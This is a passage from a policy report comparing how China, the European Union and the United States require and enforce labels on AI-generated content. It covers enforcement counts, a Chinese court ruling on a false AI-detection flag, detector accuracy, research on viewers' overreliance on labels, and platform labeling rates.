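Neither phase provides a measure of missing labels. The CAC's July statement listed poor labeling among the first phase's targets, along with unregistered models, weak safety filters and "data poisoning" (planting bad material for AI models to absorb), but gave no separate count for labels. The second phase covered false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors and networks of fake accounts. The September statement's examples included accounts that had used AI to turn classic novels such as *Journey to the West* into videos with lurid stories, which would have been targets even if correctly labeled.

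The February count comes closest to measuring unlabeled content, but it also includes fabrications that were illegal with or without a label. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives a larger number, but it is weak evidence because it is an AI-generated entry in the organization's incident database.

The totals also look smaller when compared with the amount of content produced. People in China made more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). That is about 5.5 million a day. The entire second phase removed roughly as many items, of all kinds, as people made AI clips on an average day the year before.

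### When the platform is wrong

Pressure to catch unlabeled AI content gives platforms a reason to flag too much. In one case, a platform that required authors to label AI material mistook a user's short written answer for unlabeled AI content. It hid the answer and barred the user, Tang, from posting for a day. Tang appealed to the platform without success and then sued for breach of contract, according to the Beijing Internet Court's case summary.

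The platform told the court that software had flagged the answer and a human reviewer had confirmed the result. Its stated reason was that the text lacked obvious signs of human emotion, Guangming Online reported. It refused to explain how the detection worked, claiming it was a technical secret.

The court accepted that the contract allowed the platform to check for AI content and act on what it found, but held that the platform needed a reasonable basis for its decision. The court considered it unrealistic to ask Tang for drafts or source files, because people write such answers on the spot. The platform controlled the software and its results, so it had to provide evidence or an explanation. It had provided neither, and the court ordered it to restore the answer and delete the violation from its records.

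This matters especially for short texts, because an author usually can't prove that they wrote a few sentences themselves. A platform that can't use secrecy as a defense has to keep some record of why it flagged a post. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that Zhao Changxin, the court's vice-president, also advised platforms to give reasons for their penalties, offer an easy appeal and match the penalty to the offense.

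The ruling concerned a hidden post and a ban, so it does not settle whether a user can challenge a mere notice that a post is "suspected" of being AI-generated. The dispute may predate the 2025 measures, because the court relied on the user contract instead and did not give the date of the judgment when it publicized the case on 10 November 2026.

There is also no count of how many users are in Tang's position. China National Radio reported that the court received 2,970 disputes over platforms' penalties in 2025 and 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026, but these include disputes over frozen payments, banned livestreamers and fines on online shops.

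The same court decided a defamation case in March 2026 that some coverage has linked to labeling. A user had asked an AI tool for a voice-over script about a livestreamer who had died. The tool drew on online articles, and the user recorded the script and published it as a video. The video's claims included that the livestreamer had worked 15 hours a day and that the team had pressed for more broadcasts despite medical advice to rest. The livestreamer's agency sued and won an apology and some compensation.

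China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reported that the user had also broken the rules by failing to label the video. The court's own account does not mention a label. The court held the user liable for failing to verify the claims or name their sources, and rejected AI authorship as an excuse. The user would probably have been held liable even if the video had been correctly labeled.

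### Ten months of labels in practice

Qian's study covers providers, platforms and users during the first ten months of the 2025 measures. It draws on the rules, companies' policies, other research and Qian's browsing of Chinese apps. Qian did not take a random sample or count how many AI videos lacked labels, so the study shows where the system fails but not how often.

Three ByteDance services handle visible labels differently. Dramart, which makes short AI videos, points users to an unlabeled option and explains its legal requirements. Jimeng puts a visible mark on free users' output but not on paying subscribers' copies. Seedance 2.0, a video service for customers abroad, omits the visible mark by default, though some people in China also use it.

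Selling clean copies is not in itself a violation, because the article 9 exemption does not regulate price. But the paid option turns an exception meant for professional needs into a reason to subscribe. Qian considers any estimate of how much providers earn this way speculative. In April the CAC also penalized Jimeng, among other products, but did not connect the penalty to the paid option.

Some sellers openly offer to remove labels. When a file has no label, platforms have to rely on detection software and human reviewers. In February 2026, after the CAC had pressed platforms to act, a researcher from ChinaTalk still found many unlabeled AI videos on Xiaohongshu. Qian found the same there and on WeChat's video channels in early June, after the national campaign had begun. Both looked only at videos they could recognize as AI-made, so they would have missed the most convincing fakes.

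Qian cites tests of commercial detectors that scored 91 percent on wholly AI-generated images but only 55 percent on real images partly edited by AI. If the second score means accuracy on an even mix of real and edited images, it is barely better than guessing. Other detectors' scores fell by up to 40 percentage points on images from models absent from their training data. These results show that detection is hard, but Qian gives no comparable figures for Chinese platforms' own systems, such as those of Douyin and Xiaohongshu.

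Platforms have also angered creators by wrongly flagging their work as AI-generated. Xiaohongshu and Weibo users complain that this happens to posts they wrote by following popular templates. Digital artists find "may contain AI" notices on their work, and some now livestream themselves drawing to prove that they made it. Qian suggests that wrongly flagged users look for ways around detection, which makes detection harder.

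Even a fairly accurate detector would produce many such complaints. Xiaohongshu receives more than 9 million posts a day. Suppose, for illustration, that people made 8 million of them without AI and the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of those. Human reviewers would face 80,000 mistaken flags a day, far more than they could examine carefully.

Xiaohongshu reported handling more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct from January to April 2026. Over 800,000 were AI-run accounts, which the labeling rules barely cover, and nearly 150,000 were fake AI-generated posts. Qian sees a commercial motive for this enforcement, since Xiaohongshu depends on users believing that they are talking to other people. A platform that earns money from traffic alone has less reason to be strict. If Qian is right, a platform's business model affects how often viewers see accurate labels as much as the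 CAC does.

### Do labels help viewers judge what they see?

Even a perfectly enforced label helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested this for images. They first held five online focus groups with 18 people from the European Union and the United States. Participants thought labels would help them avoid deception but doubted that platforms would apply them well.

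The researchers then surveyed 1,354 participants, following a preregistered plan (one fixed in advance). Each participant judged whether news posts with images were true. Both the true and the false posts included some with AI-generated images and some with human-made ones, so the researchers could tell whether labels made people think harder about the claims or simply trust whatever had no label.

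The labels had the effect lawmakers hope for, making participants less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. But participants also became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labeled AI images. The researchers attribute this to overreliance on the labels, because participants treated information about how an image was made as evidence of whether the claim was true.

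In China, for example, a label would probably have made people more doubtful of the fake picture of a trapped child after the 2025 Tibet earthquake. But if someone had posted a real photograph from an older earthquake and claimed that it came from Tibet, the labeling system could have made the false claim more believable.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels reduced belief in misleading AI images, but they tested only misleading AI images, so they could not have detected these side effects. Altay and Gilardi found that labels on headlines lowered trust even when the headlines were true, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole article. Li and Yang found no significant effect of labels on how accurate readers thought a text was. In two studies of deepfake videos, warnings made viewers more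 suspicious of genuine videos as well.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to China, where viewers see AI notices constantly and may have learned to ignore them. The survey also can't show whether Chinese viewers read "suspected of being AI-generated" differently from a firm statement. But the overreliance it found would be a particular problem on platforms that miss many fakes. Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with misinformation warnings. When some posts carried warnings, people trusted the rest more because they assumed someone had checked those posts. If Chinese viewers react the same way, labeling most of the harmless AI clips could make the unlabeled fakes more convincing.

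## How the European Union and the United States handle the same problem

The European Union also relies on labels, but it makes fewer people responsible for them. Its main rule is article 50 of the AI Act, the general AI law it adopted in 2024. Article 50(2) requires the provider of a system that generates or alters text, images, audio or video to mark the output in machine-readable form and give people a way to detect the mark. Article 50(4) requires "deployers", the companies and individuals who use such a system professionally, to tell their audience when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

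The two duties roughly match China's implicit and explicit labels. But China normally requires the provider to add both, while in Europe a provider that marks its files properly can leave the visible label to whoever uses the system.

### What counts as a deepfake

Article 3(60) of the EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely seem authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic newsreader invented by a company can be a deepfake, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. Under the guidelines, the creator's intentions don't matter, and a creator who can foresee that children or elderly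 people will watch has to consider whether the clip would fool them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

Providers need not mark the results of standard editing, such as noise reduction. Makers of obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works must still disclose a deepfake, but they may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Uses that the law authorizes for fighting crime are also exempt.

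The exception for personal use probably matters most. Someone who uses AI only for personal purposes is not a deployer, and the European Commission's examples of such people include individuals who make deepfakes and post them on social media. They become deployers once the activity regularly brings in money. China's 2025 measures, by contrast, require every uploader to declare AI content.

### Dates and fines

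Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the EU postponed one part of it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output. New systems and professional users who publish deepfakes got no extra time. The longer and better-known delays, to December 2027 and August 2028, concern "high-risk" systems and do not affect labeling.

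The Omnibus also banned the sale or use of systems whose purpose is to generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, which took effect on 2 December, applies even if the images are labeled, and it extends to general image generators that can easily produce such images and lack adequate safeguards.

Fines for breaching article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. For large companies the higher figure is the limit, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, far above the maximum under China's Cybersecurity Law. National authorities enforce most of article 50, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible where one company built both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, as with several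 of the best-known chatbots and image generators.

### The code of practice and C2PA

The AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but it doesn't prescribe a format. For that, companies can turn to a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in final form on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Companies that don't sign it must prove by other means that their marks comply, and can expect more questions from regulators.

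The code calls for providers to mark content with both digitally signed metadata and a watermark that people can't perceive. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the drafters wanted several layers of marking because no single technique is currently enough. Fingerprinting, keeping a record of outputs to compare files against, is optional. For deployers, the code includes standard EU icons. The March draft had one for content made entirely by AI and another for human-made content that someone had altered with AI.

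IPTC (2026) points out that only C2PA fits the code's description of signed metadata, although the code doesn't name it. C2PA is a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. When a generator that supports C2PA makes a video, it writes a record of which tool made the file, computes a hash of the picture and sound, and signs the record with a secret key. A viewer's software then recomputes the hash and checks the signature against a list of trusted signers. If somebody has altered the video or moved the record to another file, the check fails. An editing program can add its own signed record and keep the earlier ones.

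China's metadata entry keeps no such history, and signing it is optional. But every provider in China must use the entry, so platforms know exactly what to look for.

Metadata labels can be lost under both the European and Chinese rules. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) notes that social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. The code's second layer, watermarking, matters for this reason, and it makes the European approach technically stronger than the Chinese one, which only encourages watermarks. The same paper examined 50 widely used image generators before the European duty applied and found that only 38 percent had adequate machine-readable marking.

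### What large platforms must do in Europe

A platform that only hosts other people's deepfakes has no duties under article 50, though the Commission "strongly encourages" it to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, goes further. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on deepfakes, and a simple tool for users to indicate them, among the measures a platform may take. The provision covers fakes made with any technique, including ordinary editing software.

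This duty is weaker than China's three compulsory checks on every upload, because a large platform can argue that it controls the risk in another way, and small platforms are exempt. Platforms do seem to prefer methods other than labeling. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examined the public database where platforms report their moderation decisions under the DSA. Between September 2023 and April 2026, platforms filed about 153 million reports on content they had classed as synthetic media. About 130 million were for removals, 19 million for demotions, and only 1.4 million, or 0.9 percent, for labels. Sekwenz cautions that platforms may label content without reporting it, and may have removed some items for reasons unrelated to AI.

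### American law, piece by piece

The United States has no general federal counterpart to article 50. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 bills and laws on tracking or labeling AI content, most of them American, from the three years to January 2025. Only seven had passed. Existing duties come from separate laws with different aims. Two of these laws matter most for the kinds of fakes that China regulates.

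California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, comes closest to a labeling law. An October 2025 amendment moved its start from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as article 50. The act applies to providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users, and covers images, audio and video but not text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure with their name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer users an optional visible label and provide a free public tool for checking whether their system made a file. The tool must not reveal personal data about whoever made the content.

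From 1 January 2027, the amendment will also require large platforms to check uploads for standard provenance data, let users inspect it, and avoid knowingly stripping it where that is technically feasible. Starting in 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let buyers embed provenance data in real photographs. California's approach includes evidence that a picture is genuine, which China's labels don't provide.

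The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real or convincing AI forgeries. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Removal helps that person far more than a label would, but the act has no labeling rules and doesn't cover other fakes, such as a fake earthquake photograph or a cloned voice in an advertisement.

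American lawmakers also have less freedom to require visible labels. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of another California law, this one on election deepfakes, partly because the notice it required on a parody video would have filled the whole screen.

### The face-swap video under each law

Suppose the user who put a colleague's face into a dance clip with SwapApp lives in Paris and posts the clip on ClipSite for fun. SwapApp must mark the file and give people a way to detect the mark, even if the company is based outside the EU. It doesn't have to check who the user is, prompt the user to get the colleague's consent, or put a caption on the clip. The user doesn't have to label the clip, because it is personal. If ClipSite is very large, it is expected under the DSA to manage the risks from such clips, probably by labeling them. If it is small, the clip can lawfully appear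 without a label.

If the user is a paid influencer and the clip advertises shoes, the influencer is a deployer and must clearly disclose that the clip is a deepfake by the time viewers first see it. The hidden mark isn't enough, since viewers can't see it.

In California, if SwapApp has more than a million monthly users, it must embed the hidden disclosure and offer a visible label. The user may decline the label, and the AI Transparency Act imposes no duty on that user, whether or not the user is paid. ClipSite has no duty under the act until January 2027. From then on, if it is large enough, it must show viewers the provenance data it finds.

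These rules do little for the colleague. In Europe, the colleague could rely on data protection law or rights over one's own image, which apply with or without a label. If the clip were sexual, the TAKE IT DOWN Act would let the colleague have it removed within two days anywhere in the United States. Of the three labeling regimes, only China's even requires the app to mention the colleague's consent.

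| | China | European Union | California's AI Transparency Act | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers, platforms, app stores and users | Providers, professional users and, under the DSA, very large platforms | Large providers; large platforms from 2027 and device makers from 2028 | Anyone who publishes; platforms that host users' content |
| Content covered | AI-made text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Hidden marks: AI-made text, images, audio and video. Visible labels: deepfakes and some public-interest text | AI-made images, audio and video | Intimate images published without consent, real or AI-made |
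| Binding format? | Yes, the labeling standard | No, a voluntary code | The act lists the data to include but not the file format | No labels |
| Must users identify themselves? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Must services file beforehand? | Yes, if they can influence public opinion | No | No | No |
| Penalties | Warnings, suspension and app removal; fines only through other laws | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; up to 6% under the DSA | $5,000 per violation for each day | Up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor; civil penalties for platforms |

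### What happens when people upload AI content in the West

Chinese platforms miss many AI videos, and it is fairer to compare their practice with what platforms do in the EU than with what European law promises. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested how Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube label AI content in the EU. On 21 September 2026, the researchers asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Not every tool made both, so they had 17 files, 15 of them with detectable AI signals. They posted these from new, empty accounts and checked after 24 hours whether the platform had added a label.

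| Platform | Uploads | Labeled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 | 82% |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| X | 17 | 7 | 41% |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Total | 59 | 36 | 61% |

The test was easy because nobody had cropped the files, recorded them off a screen or removed their metadata. TikTok lists C2PA among its detection methods, yet it missed both files from OpenAI's tools, which carried valid C2PA records. When the researchers downloaded their posts, the platforms had stripped most of the original signals, although the hidden watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools check for seemed to survive. That supports the code's provision for a watermark as well.

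Only one of seven uploads of files from Kling, a Chinese video generator, got a label, even though the files had metadata and a visible watermark. Perhaps, though this is a guess, Western platforms don't check the metadata fields that Chinese companies use. The same mismatch occurs with foreign pictures on Chinese platforms.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 of them by hand. Among 400 posts found with keywords such as "flood", "war" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes. The platforms displayed an AI label on only 14 of these (33 percent). The true rate could be lower, because the researchers counted a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs and probably missed the most convincing fakes.

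The numbers are small, and many generators still had until December to comply with the marking duty. The uploads also came from one set of accounts over a short period. Still, they give Europe a measured rate, which China lacks. Qian's study of Chinese platforms did not measure one, so the two studies cannot show whether Douyin does better than Instagram. Repeating the upload test on Douyin and Xiaohongshu would take few resources and would reveal more about compliance than the CAC's removal totals do.

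### Labels and censorship

Critics of the Chinese approach object less to the labels than to the identity checks, algorithm filing and content screening that come with them. The provisions that require labels on fake videos also forbid using the technology to harm the nation's image. Emmie Hine and Luciano Floridi warned early, in *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability, but at what cost?* (2022), that making platforms responsible for social stability could restrict freedom online. They saw the draft provisions as the Communist Party protecting itself from a new technology. Sheehan, in a 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, called information control a central goal of China's main AI regulations, though he stressed that they do other things too.

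Satire is the clearest example of the problem. The European Commission describes an altered image that puts a real politician in a scene to mock a policy. In Europe, this qualifies for the lighter form of disclosure. In China, a similar clip could still count as harming the nation's image even if it were correctly labeled, and the provider would have its maker's phone number. People who know this will probably make fewer such clips, an effect that enforcement statistics won't capture.

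China's CAC, by contrast, explained the labels required by the 2025 measures as a way to help people recognize false information and to reduce misuse of the technology while the industry grows. Zhang Linghan, the law professor who described the drafters' thinking about unlabeled uploads, also stresses fraud and impersonation, and defends sharing responsibility among everyone from the company that generates a clip to the platform that shows it.

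China's rules cover more of the chain from the AI provider to the user who posts the content. EU rules leave out private individuals who post deepfakes and the small platforms that host them, and California's leave out users altogether. China also enforces its rules against fraud and impersonation, as its campaign against fake celebrity endorsements showed. The metadata entry China requires does not contain the user's name, so an ordinary viewer can't use it to identify anyone.

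Preventing fraud is a poor justification for China's rules as a whole. A competent fraudster can avoid both the label and the identity check. Identity checks help the police trace less careful offenders, but they work just as well for tracing a satirist. The ban on harming the nation's image has nothing to do with fraud. The EU and California require hidden marks without making anyone register to use a generator, so labeling is possible without the other rules.
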